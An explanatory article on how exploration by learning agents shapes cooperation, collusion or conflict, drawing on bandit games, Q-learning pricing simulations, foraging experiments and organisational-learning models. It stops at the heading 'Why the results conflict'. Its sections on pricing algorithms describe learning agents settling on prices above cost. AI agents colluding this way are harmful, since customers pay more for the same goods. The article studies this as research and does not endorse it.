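# How exploration by learning agents leads to cooperation, collusion or conflict

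## What is exploration, and what changes when the other agents are learning too?

Exploration means trying an action that does not currently look best in order to learn its value, while exploitation means taking the action that looks best. Any agent that learns from the results of its own choices, such as an animal looking for food, a firm setting a price or a computer program, has to divide its time between the two, because it can learn an action's value only by taking it. When several agents learn side by side, one agent's exploration also changes the others' rewards and what they learn. Its trials therefore help determine whether the group settles into cooperation, collusion against outsiders, or conflict.

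### One learner

The simplest version of the problem is the two-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options of unknown value. Suppose the left arm always pays 5, while the right arm pays 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 6. The agent tries each arm once and from then on takes whichever has the higher average so far. With probability 0.4, its first try of the right arm pays nothing, leaving it with estimates of 5 and 0. It then never tries the right arm again, because pulling the left arm doesn't change its estimate of the right. For as long as it plays, it earns on average 1 less per period than the right arm would pay.

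An agent that picked an arm at random in one period out of ten would return to the right arm about once every twenty periods and find the error. After learning that the right arm was better, it would still pull the left arm about once every twenty periods, which would lower its average reward per period by 0.05.

Much of the research on learning agents in markets uses Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with one estimate, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. The state is whatever the agent can observe before it chooses, such as last period's prices. After taking action a in state s, the agent receives a payoff π, arrives in a new state s′, and revises a single entry of the table. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, give the rule as follows:

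new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the new experience. The discount factor δ, below 1, sets how much later payoffs count, and the last term is the highest estimate in the new state. Estimates for actions the agent did not take do not change, so an estimate that is too low can persist until the agent takes that action again. Whether it does depends on a separate exploration rule, and four such rules are common.

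| Rule | How the agent chooses | How it behaves |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | The best-looking action with probability 1 − ε, otherwise any action at random | Tries promising and hopeless alternatives equally often, for as long as ε stays above zero |
| Softmax | Each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where T is the temperature | Tries close rivals of the best action often and poor ones rarely |
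| Optimistic initialisation | Always the best-looking action, but every estimate starts too high | Tries everything early, then stops |
| Upper confidence bound | The action with the highest Q(a) + c√(ln t / N(a)), where N(a) counts its uses in t periods and c sets the strength of the bonus | Returns to neglected actions, at longer and longer intervals |

In softmax, a temperature setting controls how much an agent explores. If an agent estimates the values of two actions at 2 and 1, it picks the action with the higher estimate 73 percent of the time at temperature 1, 52 percent at temperature 10, and almost always at temperature 0.1. *Convergence and Connectivity* (2025), a study of Q-learning in networks of agents, uses softmax because lowering the temperature moves an agent smoothly from exploring to exploiting.

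Optimistic initialisation makes an agent explore without randomness by starting it with inflated estimates of what each action will yield. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) explain in *Algorithmic collusion* that each action the agent tries yields less than estimated, so the estimate for that action falls while the others stay the same. The agent then switches to another action, and this continues until the estimates are in line with actual payoffs. After that the agent stops exploring, which is a problem if the environment later changes.

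In a stable environment, a single Q-learning agent is guaranteed to converge to the best possible policy if it keeps trying every action in every state and reduces its exploration at a suitable pace.

### Several learners

That guarantee assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same probability of producing each result. A second learner breaks this assumption. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that an agent's expected return can change even if the rules of the game and its own policy stay fixed, because the other agents have updated their policies.

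A prisoner's dilemma illustrates this. In this two-player game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) uses a version with money. Two players start with 2 dollars each. Each can keep the money (defect, D) or put it in a common pool (cooperate, C), which is multiplied by a factor g and split equally between them. With g = 1.8, each player ends with 3.60 dollars if both cooperate and 2.00 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator ends with 1.80 and the defector with 3.80. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own strategy.

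Two ε-greedy Q-learners, A and B, now play this game with ε = 0.1, so each chooses the action it rates lower in one period out of twenty on average. To keep the arithmetic short, neither has any memory of past play, δ is 0, and α is 0.5, so each new estimate is the average of the old estimate and the latest payoff. The starting values are illustrative.

| Period | A plays | B plays | Payoffs (A, B) | A's estimates afterwards (C, D) | B's estimates afterwards (C, D) |
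|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 3.00, 2.60 | 3.00, 2.60 |
| 1 | C | C | 3.60, 3.60 | 3.30, 2.60 | 3.30, 2.60 |
| 2 | D, at random | C | 3.80, 1.80 | 3.30, 3.20 | 2.55, 2.60 |
| 3 | C | D | 1.80, 3.80 | 2.55, 3.20 | 2.55, 3.20 |
| 4 | D | D | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.55, 2.60 | 2.55, 2.60 |

B cooperates in periods 1 and 2, but its payoff halves in the second. B's table doesn't record A's action, so the whole loss lowers B's estimate of the value of cooperating. Banchio and Mantegazza call Q-learning misspecified in games because it estimates payoffs as a function of the agent's own action alone, when they also depend on the other player's action.

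The fall in B's estimate is just enough to make defection look best. B therefore defects in period 3 with no random draw involved, A's estimate of cooperation falls in turn, and by period 4 both are defecting. One more round of mutual defection takes the estimate for D down to 2.30, below the 2.55 for C, and in period 6 both go back to cooperating. By then the two tables are identical and the agents switch together, a small case of what Banchio and Mantegazza call spontaneous coupling. (Their own simulations use a learning rate of 0.05, so swings of this kind take many more periods.)

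A defects at random in period 2, as an experiment that lasts one period. B defects in period 3 because of what it has learned, and continues until new payoffs reverse that learning. Either defection alone would make the environment unstable for the other agent. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) calls the result the "moving target problem", in which each agent is trying to learn the best reply to behaviour that is changing in response to its own.

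According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory, agents that learn as if they were alone may never converge, except in a few special settings, but they often perform tolerably in experiments. For example, Calvano and colleagues had no theorem establishing whether the algorithms in their 2020 pricing simulations would converge. Nearly all of them did, after anywhere from about 400,000 to several million periods, but only once experimentation had almost ceased.

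### Repeated play, prices and the collusion index

If the players meet only once, the prisoner's dilemma has a single equilibrium, in which both defect. In a repeated game, the same players meet many times and can remember what happened, so they can base today's action on yesterday's, and cooperation can become an equilibrium too. Suppose each player in the money game would respond to a single defection by defecting forever. Defecting then gains 0.20 today but loses 1.60 in every later period, so any player whose discount factor exceeds one ninth does better by cooperating. The two learners in the table had no memory, so this kind of threat could not have supported their cooperation.

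Price competition is the same kind of dilemma with more actions. In Bertrand competition, the standard economic model, sellers set prices at the same time and customers then decide what to buy from whom. The 2023 study by Calvano and colleagues uses a simple version with two sellers of an identical product, a cost of 1 per unit, and customers who together buy one unit at any price up to 2. If both sellers charge 2, each serves half the market and earns 0.50. A seller that cuts its price to 1.90 takes every customer and earns 0.90. The other seller then has the same reason to cut its price further, and the undercutting stops only near cost. With the 15 possible prices in the simulations, the equilibrium is the first price above cost, about 1.07.

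When products differ, a seller keeps some customers even if it charges more than its rivals, so the equilibrium price is higher than when products are identical. In the main 2020 simulations, the equilibrium price is about 47 percent above cost. The monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, is roughly twice as far above cost.

Those two benchmarks give the collusion index its ends. It is 0 at the Nash outcome and 1 at the monopoly outcome, and a result in between gets its place by proportion. Calvano and colleagues compute it from profits:

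index = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

One can also compute it from prices rather than profits. In the bare market the two versions agree, because customers buy the same amount at any price up to 2. With cost as the lower benchmark, a common price of 1.50 scores 0.5 either way. The versions differ where customers buy less as prices rise. Profit then flattens out near the monopoly price, so a price halfway between the lower benchmark and the monopoly price will usually bring in more than half of the extra profit. A score of 0.8 based on profits is therefore not quite the same finding as a score of 0.8 based on prices.

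Averaging scores across sellers can also hide differences between them. In *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2025) simulate airlines selling seats before a departure date. They point out that individual scores of 0.1 and 0.1, 0 and 0.2, and −0.1 and 0.3 all have the same mean, although in the last pair one seller is doing well at the other's expense, unlike in a cartel. Their index takes square roots before averaging and squares the result (keeping the sign of negative scores), which gives 0.10, 0.05 and about 0.01 for the three pairs.

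No version of the index can show why prices are high. The sellers may avoid undercutting each other because retaliation would make it unprofitable, or their algorithms may have failed to learn that undercutting would be profitable. Calvano and colleagues call the first case genuine collusion and the second spurious, though customers pay the same in both.

### Cooperation, collusion and conflict

Two sellers who both hold their price at 2 have escaped a social dilemma, as the two investors did when both paid into the pool. A social dilemma is a game in which individually best choices leave every player worse off than joint restraint would. The sellers are cooperating with each other, but from the customers' point of view this is collusion, because they pay 2 for something that costs 1. Customers buy the same amount at either price, so the sellers gain exactly what the customers lose. The investment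 game affects only the investors, so their cooperation harms no one else.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda, warns that success in making AI systems cooperate could harm those outside the cooperating group and damage useful competition. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for ways of sustaining cooperation among language-model agents, urges caution in using its results for the same reason. So we can't call a way of exploring good or bad just because it leads agents to cooperate. A method that helps delivery robots work together might also help petrol stations keep prices high.

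Conflict needs a wide definition. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the word for any failure to cooperate among agents whose interests partly overlap and partly clash, a broader meaning than usual, as it notes. This includes mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma, price wars, and attacks that damage a rival directly. Whether conflict is bad can also depend on whose interests are considered. Ordinary price competition is mutual defection for the sellers, but competition law exists to protect it. By contrast, an attack that destroys what a rival has may benefit nobody.

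### Five features of exploration

Knowing only that agents explore more is not enough to predict which of these outcomes a group will reach, because exploration can vary in at least five ways: how much the agents explore, what method they use, when they explore and which others explore at the same time, who bears any losses, and who sees the results.

The amount of exploration depends on how ε changes over time as well as on its value in any one period. In the 2020 simulations, ε starts at 1 and decays as e^(−βt). At β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, the value used for most of the detailed results, an algorithm acts at random about two thirds of the time after 100,000 periods and less than 2 percent of the time after a million. Random trials alone reach each of the 3,375 entries in its table about 20 times. Calvano and colleagues regard 4 such visits as barely enough for decent learning. The method of exploration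 also matters. In the bare Bertrand market, algorithms without memory that explored at random learned to price close to cost, while those that relied on optimistic initialisation ended up pricing well above it.

The timing of exploration matters when agents can learn something only by acting together. *Kant-Q* (2026), a learning algorithm for symmetric games, learns only from steps at which all the agents take the same action. If N agents each explore independently with probability ε, choosing uniformly among m actions, the probability that they all take a given action that none of them currently favours is (ε/m)^N. For four agents with two actions and ε = 0.1, that is once in 160,000 tries. *Kant-Q* therefore uses a shared random seed, agreed before play, so that every agent draws the same random action at every step. After a fixed number of these steps, all the agents switch to exploiting.

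Agents can also coordinate by all keeping their policies constant at the same time. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) describes schemes that do this during common exploration phases, so that every agent can measure its payoffs accurately. It also notes that agents with no central organiser may not be able to keep a common timetable, which is a drawback of these schemes.

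A bandit player bears all the losses from its own exploration, but when other agents are present, some of the losses can fall on them. In the worked example, A's random defection raised A's payoff by 0.20 and lowered B's by 1.80. Exploration also does slower harm, because one algorithm's experiments add noise to the data from which the other learns. Calvano and colleagues conclude that experimentation can be excessive even if one ignores the short-run profit it sacrifices. *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that standard exploration methods don't account for these effects on other learners because they were designed for a single learner.

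Finally, the result of a trial may be private or public. When B received a low payoff in period 2, it could not tell whether A had changed its policy or was exploring at random. Sellers on an online marketplace can often look up one another's current and past prices, but not the resulting profits. An agent that can see both a neighbour's action and its payoff has less reason to try that action itself.

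## Who explores when others can use what is found?

When an oil company drills an untested site, its neighbours learn whether the site holds oil without paying for a well. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) extends the bandit model to this situation by letting several players face the same two arms and learn from one another's trials. What one player learns is a public good, because everyone can use it without leaving less for others. But only the player who makes the trial bears its cost, so each player has a reason to free-ride by letting the others explore.

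### The exponential bandit game

Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, study a version of the problem that is simple enough to solve exactly. Each of N players has a safe arm, which pays s per unit of time, and a risky arm, which is either good for everybody or bad for everybody. A good arm pays lump sums at random times. On average, it makes λ payments per unit of time, worth g in total, where g is greater than s. Players can divide their time between the arms, and everyone sees all choices and payoffs. A bad arm never pays, so one payoff from any player's risky arm proves that the risky arms are good, and everyone uses them from then on.

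Until that happens, every moment without a payoff is bad news. Let p be the probability that the players give to the arm being good, and let K be the number of players now using it. Over a short time dt, a good arm would pay one of them with probability Kλdt. If no payoff comes, Bayes' rule changes the belief by

dp = −Kλp(1 − p)dt

The belief falls faster when more players explore. How far it falls depends on the total time that all players have spent on the risky arm.

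A player who cares only about the present will use the risky arm as long as its expected payoff, pg, exceeds s. This gives the myopic cut-off, p = s/g. A patient player goes on for longer, because a breakthrough would raise its income for good. Let r be the rate at which players discount the future, and let μ = r/λ. Keller and colleagues show that N players who want the highest joint payoff should all use the risky arm until the belief falls to

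p*_N = μs / [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs]

and should then all give up. Take s = 1, g = 2 and μ = 1. The myopic cut-off is 1/2. The formula reduces to 1/(N + 2), so one player alone stops at 1/3, while five players should go on to 1/7.

Comparing losses and gains at these two beliefs shows where free-riding comes from. A player on the risky arm gives up s − gp per unit of time for a chance of raising its income permanently from s to g. Near the cut-off, this chance is worth p(g − s)/μ. At a belief of 1/3, the loss and the gain are both 1/3, so a lone player breaks even. At 1/7, the player who explores gives up 5/7, and each of the five players gains 1/7. The group breaks even, but the player who explores loses more than it gains.

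To study what happens when each player looks after its own payoff, Keller and colleagues concentrate on Markov strategies, in which a player's choice depends only on the current belief and not on who did what earlier. Exactly one equilibrium in these strategies has all players behaving alike, and in it exploration ends when the belief falls to 1/3, no matter how many players there are. Exploration cannot end sooner, because a player would still find it worthwhile to continue alone if all the others had stopped. It does not continue below 1/3, because there a player expects to lose more from a trial than to gain from it.

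Exploration also slows down well before it ends. In our example, five players use the risky arm full-time only while the belief is above about 0.48. Below that, each divides its time so that the others are indifferent between the two arms. At a belief of 0.4, a lone player would spend all of its time on the risky arm, while the five players together spend the equivalent of about 17 percent of one player's time on it.

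In other equilibria, the players take turns as the pioneer. Turns are unavoidable if every player uses only one arm at a time. Suppose that player A stopped early and left player B to explore alone until the end. A would get all the later information without exploring, and would therefore have better prospects than B. But in this game better prospects make a player more willing to explore, so A would not want to stop first. If the players change roles only a finite number of times, the last one to explore faces the same problem as a player with no companions. Exploration therefore ends at 1/3 again, but it gets there faster when the players share the burden more evenly.

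Keller and colleagues also construct equilibria with infinitely many, ever shorter turns, in which nobody is the last to explore and the belief can fall almost to 1/7. It would be unwise to rely much on these equilibria because, as Hörner, Klein and Rady (2021) point out in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, they have no counterpart when players can change their actions only at fixed intervals, however short.

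### Encouragement and threats

Bolton and Harris described an "encouragement effect" that works against free-riding. In their model, the income from the risky arm fluctuates continuously around an average that depends on whether the arm is good, so evidence builds up gradually. When one player's trial goes well, the others become more hopeful and explore more. The first player is still unsure about the arm, so it gains from what they find. This prospect can make a player willing to explore even when it is pessimistic enough that it would have stopped if it were alone.

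According to Keller and colleagues, the effect occurs only if a player's trial can increase the others' future exploration and that exploration is still useful to the player. The exponential game never meets both conditions, because only a breakthrough can make the others explore more, and after a breakthrough there is nothing left to learn.

Even where the presence of other players encourages exploration, the effect may be small. Hörner and colleagues give an example with five players in which a bad arm pays a fifth as often as a good one, so a payoff is evidence, but not proof, that the arm is good. A lone player stops exploring when the believed probability that the arm is good falls to 0.455. In the symmetric Markov equilibrium, the five players stop at 0.450, although it would be best for the group to continue until 0.270.

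Hörner and colleagues argue that the Markov assumption itself causes much of the free-riding. If strategies depend only on the belief, nobody can respond to a player who shirks. If players instead remember past actions, and all of them will stop exploring if any one does, a player who considers shirking must weigh what it gives up by running its own trial against the loss of everyone's trials. The group as a whole would make the same calculation. Where news arrives continuously, as in Bolton and Harris's model, such threats can support fully efficient exploration, provided that players can revise their choices often enough. In the example with five players and inconclusive payoffs, the threats lower the stopping point from 0.450 to 0.399.

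In the exponential game, threats cannot change the point at which players stop exploring. After a breakthrough, everyone will use the risky arm whether or not somebody shirked earlier, and if the last trial fails, everyone will stop anyway, so the others cannot punish a shirker in either case. Threats do speed up exploration, since in the best equilibrium all players explore full-time until the belief reaches 1/3.

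The table shows this for the example with s = 1, g = 2, μ = 1 and an initial belief of 1/2. Payoffs are discounted averages per unit of time, and a player who always used the safe arm would get 1.

| | Exploration ends at | Chance of missing a good arm | Payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player alone | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1.13 |
| Five players, symmetric Markov equilibrium | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1.15 |
| Five players, best equilibrium with threats | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1.22 |
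| Five players maximising their joint payoff | 1/7 | 1/6 | 1.29 |

Without threats, a player gains very little from having four companions. Threats recover almost half of the loss from free-riding, entirely by speeding up the search. They don't help in the half of cases where the players give up on a good arm.

### A laboratory test

*Bandits in the lab* (Hoelzemann and Klein, 2021) tested whether people behave like the players in the Markov equilibria or like those in the best equilibrium. In the experiment, 100 people played the exponential game for money in groups of two or three. The safe arm paid 10 points a second. The risky arm was good with probability 1/2, and a good one paid 2,500 points about once every 100 seconds, or 25 points a second on average. Each person played six games, which ended at random after an expected 120 seconds. A lone player should stop using the risky arm when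 their belief that it is good falls to 0.23. A pair should continue until the belief falls to 0.10, and a group of three until it falls to 0.05.

Members of every group could see their partners' choices and payoffs. In half of the groups, all members had the same kind of risky arm, so they could learn from one another. In the control groups, the quality of each member's arm was random and independent of the others', so members could learn nothing about their own arm from a partner's results.

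The most informative comparison is at beliefs between 0.23 and about 0.35, where a lone player should still explore. In the best equilibrium everyone should explore there too, but in a Markov equilibrium at least one player free-rides. In this range, members of the control groups spent 78 percent of their time on the risky arm, while members of the linked groups spent only 51 percent.

The linked groups also seem to have taken turns. Before the first breakthrough, exactly one member was exploring 63 percent of the time in linked pairs, compared with 20 percent in control pairs. For groups of three, the figures were 50 and 8 percent. People in linked pairs changed arms about three times per game, while those in control pairs changed less than once. This doesn't fit the best equilibrium, in which everybody explores and then everybody stops. Hoelzemann and Klein find this puzzling, because the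 best equilibrium also has the simplest rule to follow.

Deliberate free-riding probably does not explain the whole difference. Members of linked groups also explored less at higher beliefs, where the risky arm was the better choice whatever the others did. Members of pairs used it 68 percent of the time at those beliefs, compared with 90 percent in the control. If people were free-riding deliberately, the gap between linked and control groups should widen as the belief falls into the lower range. The gap widened for pairs, but Hoelzemann and Klein found no significant widening for groups of three. In games that went on long enough for the belief to fall below 0.23, where the model predicts that people stop exploring, members of linked groups still spent between a third and a half of their time on the risky arm.

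The linked groups explored less but earned more. Linked pairs averaged 1,236 points, compared with 1,031 without the link, though this difference was only marginally significant. Linked groups of three averaged 1,420, compared with 981. Free-riding reduced the benefit of having partners but did not eliminate it.

### Hiding results and withholding them

In the models discussed so far, every player sees all choices and payoffs. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025) analyse a two-player game in which the players take turns and see each other's choices but not each other's payoffs.

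Renault and colleagues prove that players explore at least as much when results are private as when they are public, and sometimes more, even though each player has less information. A player who has had a success will keep using the risky arm, so a player who sees the other persist must allow that the other may have succeeded. This makes it more optimistic than it would be if it could see the other's failures. Each player therefore has a reason to persist even after failing, since doing so may keep the other exploring.

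Suppose a trial costs 1, a good arm pays 20 in one trial out of ten, and the discount factor is 0.9. A player on its own would stop once its estimated probability that the arm is good fell to about 0.34. If one more trial of its own would prompt one more by the other player, it would continue until that probability fell to about 0.28.

In equilibria where the players do not randomise, the total amount of exploration on a bad arm is at least the socially optimal amount and at most twice that, so the players may explore too much rather than too little. For some starting beliefs, however, no such equilibrium exists. The players then have to randomise, and they are no longer guaranteed to explore at least the optimal amount.

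Hiding results works only if the players change their behaviour when watched. In *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2020) consider a free-rider that watches another agent run a standard bandit algorithm for its own benefit. The free-rider's regret, the expected total shortfall compared with always using the best arm, stays below a fixed limit, whereas the regret of an agent that learns alone must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of time.

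If the other agent uses the upper confidence bound rule, the free-rider doesn't need to see that agent's rewards. It can just count how often the other agent pulls each arm, because an agent that learns well ends up pulling the best arm most of the time. Many learning algorithms are like the agent being watched. Their designers have already fixed how they explore, so the algorithms don't weigh the rewards they give up by exploring against what others will gain from it, and only the designers could be tempted to free-ride.

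A group might also withhold results from members who do not contribute. Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour (2026), in *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, propose a mechanism called CAOS that relies on this alone, without payments or binding contracts. Their examples are hospitals that run trials of the same treatments, and language-model agents that work on similar problems for different users.

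In every round, each agent compares what it can expect from staying in the group with what it could earn alone, and leaves for good if staying is no better. Those who stay use the arms that a shared algorithm assigns them. After showing one another which arms they used, they report their rewards only to members who followed the plan. If they reported rewards first, an agent could use the best-looking arm, collect everyone else's results and then leave.

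Barnea and colleagues prove that following CAOS is a Nash equilibrium. If the shared algorithm is the upper confidence bound rule, their bound on each agent's regret shrinks in proportion to the number of agents, much as it would if they all cooperated. The result depends on two conditions that the exponential game does not meet. Agents must be able to keep their results from outsiders, so that information is no longer a public good. They must also be able to prove which arms they used and what they received, for instance because the environment signs each result. The full procedure takes a lot of computation because it searches for the largest group that would want to stay together. A version that needs less computation dissolves the whole group as soon as one agent leaves, and keeps the same guarantees.

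### Producers and scroungers

In the bandit game, a player who copies a discovery takes nothing away from the discoverer. But when animals feed in a group, those that join a find eat part of it, so the finder spends effort on the search and then loses some of the food.

Biologists study this with the producer-scrounger game. Each member of a group of G animals either searches for food, as a producer, or watches for the finds of others, as a scrounger. A find contains F items. The finder eats a of them before anyone else arrives, and a/F is known as the finder's share. The finder and all the scroungers then divide the remaining F − a items equally. If there are k producers and each makes one find, the payoffs, which Vacus and Korman (2023), in *Enhanced Food Availability can Deteriorate Fitness through Excessive Scrounging*, state in a more general form, are

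producer: a + (F − a)/(1 + G − k)

scrounger: k(F − a)/(1 + G − k)

Scrounging pays well when few animals do it and badly when many do. If scroungers are eating more than producers, some producers will switch, and the other way round, until both tactics pay the same. Setting the two payoffs equal and multiplying by 1 + G − k gives aG + F = kF. Dividing by FG, we get the stable share of producers:

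k/G = a/F + 1/G

In a group of ten where each find has ten items and the finder eats two before the others arrive, the stable share of producers is 0.2 + 0.1, or three out of ten. Each producer splits the remaining eight items of its find equally with the seven scroungers, so it eats 2 + 1 = 3 items. Each scrounger eats one item from each of the three finds, which also makes 3. If all ten had searched, each would have eaten 10. The group takes in 30 percent of what it could have had, which equals the share of producers because only producers find food.

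(The formula ignores the effect of one animal's switch on the total number of producers, which is not quite negligible in a group of ten. A fourth animal that took up searching would get 3.14 items instead of 3. With four producers, no single animal gains by switching, and the group takes in 40 percent.)

The finder's share largely determines how many animals search. If finders could eat five of the ten items before the others arrived, six animals would search instead of three. If the group were very large, the 1/G term would disappear and only the finder's share would keep anyone searching. The exponential bandit game has no equivalent of the finder's share, because news of a breakthrough reaches everyone at once. The producer-scrounger model is also simplified, because it leaves out fights over food.

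Experiments with captive flocks of spice finches support the main assumptions. As the proportion of scroungers in a flock rose, both scroungers and producers ate less, but the drop was smaller for producers. When searching became harder, the birds searched less and scrounged more.

Mottley and Giraldeau (2000) tested the prediction in *Experimental evidence that group foragers can converge on predicted producer–scrounger equilibria*. They used an apparatus in which a bird could act as a producer or a scrounger, but not both at once. The scroungers' feeding rate fell linearly as scroungers became more common, while the producers' rate fell slightly or not at all. The birds could switch freely between the two tactics, and after five to eight days of testing all three flocks had settled at the predicted proportions. Three flocks is a small sample, but the birds reached the equilibrium by changing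 their own behaviour, which is the kind of process the theory assumes.

Vacus and Korman show that more food can leave such a group worse off. In their version of the game, scroungers can also find some food themselves, such as fruit on low branches, but only producers can reach the high branches.

In an example with two animals, the finder's share is 20 percent and the high branches yield 1 unit to each animal that searches. If the low branches yield 1.4 units to each animal, both do best by searching, and each eats 2.4. If the low branches yield 1.6 instead, each animal does better by scrounging, whatever its partner does. It gets 2.64 rather than 2.60 if its partner searches, and 1.60 rather than 1.56 if its partner scrounges. Both therefore scrounge and eat 1.6 each, although they would eat 2.6 each if both searched, so the additional fruit has turned the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

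With two animals, intake drops at a single critical level of food. Vacus and Korman prove that with three animals, it falls over a range of levels whenever the finder's share is below one half, and their simulations with four show the same pattern. But this result disappears if finders eat only their own share and leave the rest to scroungers, because the number of scroungers then no longer affects what a producer gets. So the model is a reason to check whether easier conditions help a group, but not a general reason to expect them to hurt it.

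### Agents that reward one another's exploration

The designer of a group of learning agents can change the rewards for searching, which animals cannot do. *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) does this by rewarding agents for influencing what their peers do and find.

Four agents learn a task in which each has its own production line. At first a line makes one item every ten steps. An agent can consume an item for a reward of 1, do nothing, or explore. Exploring brings no immediate reward, but every 2,000 successful explorations raise the output of all four lines by one item, up to a maximum of five. Success is certain only if at least two agents explore in the same step. An episode lasts 5,000 steps, so one agent could not raise output by more than two items even if it explored at every step. This is a public-good problem much like the others in this section, but the agents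 must also discover for themselves that exploring has any benefit.

Agents trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method and no other incentive did badly, and got worse as training went on. A curiosity bonus, which rewards each agent for reaching situations that are new to it, improved the results. The PIMAEX agents had this bonus as well, and could also send one another messages. An agent earned an additional reward when its messages changed what another agent did, and Kölle and colleagues tried three ways of calculating that reward:

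| Variant | What an agent is rewarded for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| α | Changing another agent's behaviour, whatever comes of it | Most exploration |
| β | Changing another agent's behaviour, in proportion to the reward that agent then receives, including its curiosity bonus | Highest total earnings, but two of the four agents rarely explored |
| γ | Raising another agent's estimate of its own future rewards | Earned more than with the curiosity bonus alone |

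In the β variant, which lets an agent share in what its peers discover, two agents did most of the exploring while the other two mostly consumed, even though we might have expected this sharing to produce the most exploration. The β variant's results were also the most consistent from one episode to the next.

That division looks much like one between producers and scroungers, but it isn't necessarily a failure. Two agents exploring together are enough to guarantee success in this task, and the β group earned more than the α group, whose members explored more. Kölle and colleagues ran each variant only three times, on this one task, and no group had more than two agents coordinating their exploration. A task that needed three or four explorers at once would show whether sharing in others' rewards can lead the remaining agents to explore too.

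## Do groups find better solutions when members share everything they learn?

The bandit players and foragers of the last section explored too little because the searcher bore the burden while others shared the benefit. A group can also explore too little when nobody is free-riding. Members who quickly share what they learn soon agree and stop trying different things, and they may do so before anyone has found the best solution.

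### Learning from a shared code

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, models an organisation whose 50 members hold beliefs on 30 questions. The right answer to each question is either 1 or −1. Each member starts with a random answer to each, which can also be 0, for no opinion. The organisation also has a code, meaning the beliefs built into its rules and training, which starts at 0 on every question. Each period has two steps:

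1. Members learn from the code. Wherever the code has an opinion and a member's belief differs from it, the member switches to the code's answer with probability p₁.
2. The code learns from the better members, those who have more right answers than it does. If most of them disagree with the code on a question, the code changes to their majority view with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)^k, where k is the number who disagree with the code minus the number who agree.

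For example, if six of the better members disagree with the code, four agree, and p₂ is 0.5, then k is 2 and the code changes with probability 0.75.

The code learns from members with high total scores, but nobody in the model can check which of those members' beliefs are right, so the code also picks up their mistakes and passes them on to everyone else. Eventually all members and the code hold the same belief on every question, and nothing changes after that, even where the shared belief is wrong.

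March ran 80 simulations for each setting. When members learned quickly from the code, the organisation reached agreement sooner but knew less at the end. Final knowledge was highest when the code learned quickly from members who learned slowly.

To see why, suppose the code contains a wrong answer while 20 members still hold the right one. If p₁ is 0.9, about two will still hold it after one period and probably none after two. If p₁ is 0.1, about 18 will still hold it after one period and about seven after ten, so the code has much longer to learn the right answer from them.

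March also mixed fast learners (p₁ = 0.9) with slow ones (p₁ = 0.1). The mixed groups ended up knowing more than uniform groups with the same average learning rate. Before the members of a mixed group reached agreement, the slow learners produced most of the improvement, but the fast learners gained most of the knowledge. March points out that members have no obvious incentive to learn slowly while others learn fast, so an organisation that leaves the choice to them may have too few slow learners.

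New members can also supply variety. When members learn quickly, replacing a moderate number of them improves the code. Recruits know less on average than the people they replace, but some of what they know is not yet in the code. Turnover matters even more if the right answers change. In simulations where each answer had a 2 percent chance of flipping in each period, the code's accuracy without turnover first rose and then fell to the level of chance, because the members all agreed and could add nothing new to it. When each member had a 10 percent chance of being replaced in each period, the code stayed moderately accurate.

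A team of AI agents that run the same model and share one memory would resemble an organisation of very fast learners who start with similar beliefs. March's model gives a reason to expect such a team to settle on an answer early. But this is an extrapolation, and agents that can test their answers can correct mistakes in a way that the members in March's model cannot.

### Rugged problems

In March's model, each right answer helps regardless of the others. In many real problems the parts interact, so a change that improves one solution can make another worse. Researchers call such problems rugged because they picture the possible solutions as a landscape with many peaks, where height stands for payoff. A searcher who makes only small changes, and keeps only those that raise the payoff, will climb a nearby peak and stay there even if it is low.

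Suppose a solution consists of two digits, and 00 scores 6, 01 scores 4, 10 scores 3 and 11 scores 10. An agent at 00 that changes one digit at a time finds only worse solutions, so it stays at 6. Suppose agent A starts at 00 and agent B at 01. If B can see A's result, it copies the better solution and both are stuck at 6. If B works alone and changes a digit at random, it has an even chance of reaching 11. If B gets there and A then sees its result, A can copy it and both will score 10.

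*The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (Lazer and Friedman, 2007) simulated this kind of search in larger groups. Each agent copied its most successful contact if that contact was doing better, and otherwise tried small changes of its own. In one network every agent was connected to every other, while in another each was connected only to its near neighbours. The fully connected groups did better early on because good solutions spread fast. They did worse in the long run because they had abandoned other starting points that might have led to better solutions.

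Mason and Watts (2012) found the opposite with people. In *Collaborative learning in networks*, groups of 16 searched for good solutions to a complex problem, and each person could see the results of three others. Across the eight networks tested, groups did better in the efficient ones, where information takes few steps to reach everyone. People in efficient networks also explored more, whereas Lazer and Friedman's model would predict that faster information reduces exploration.

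### Why the results conflict

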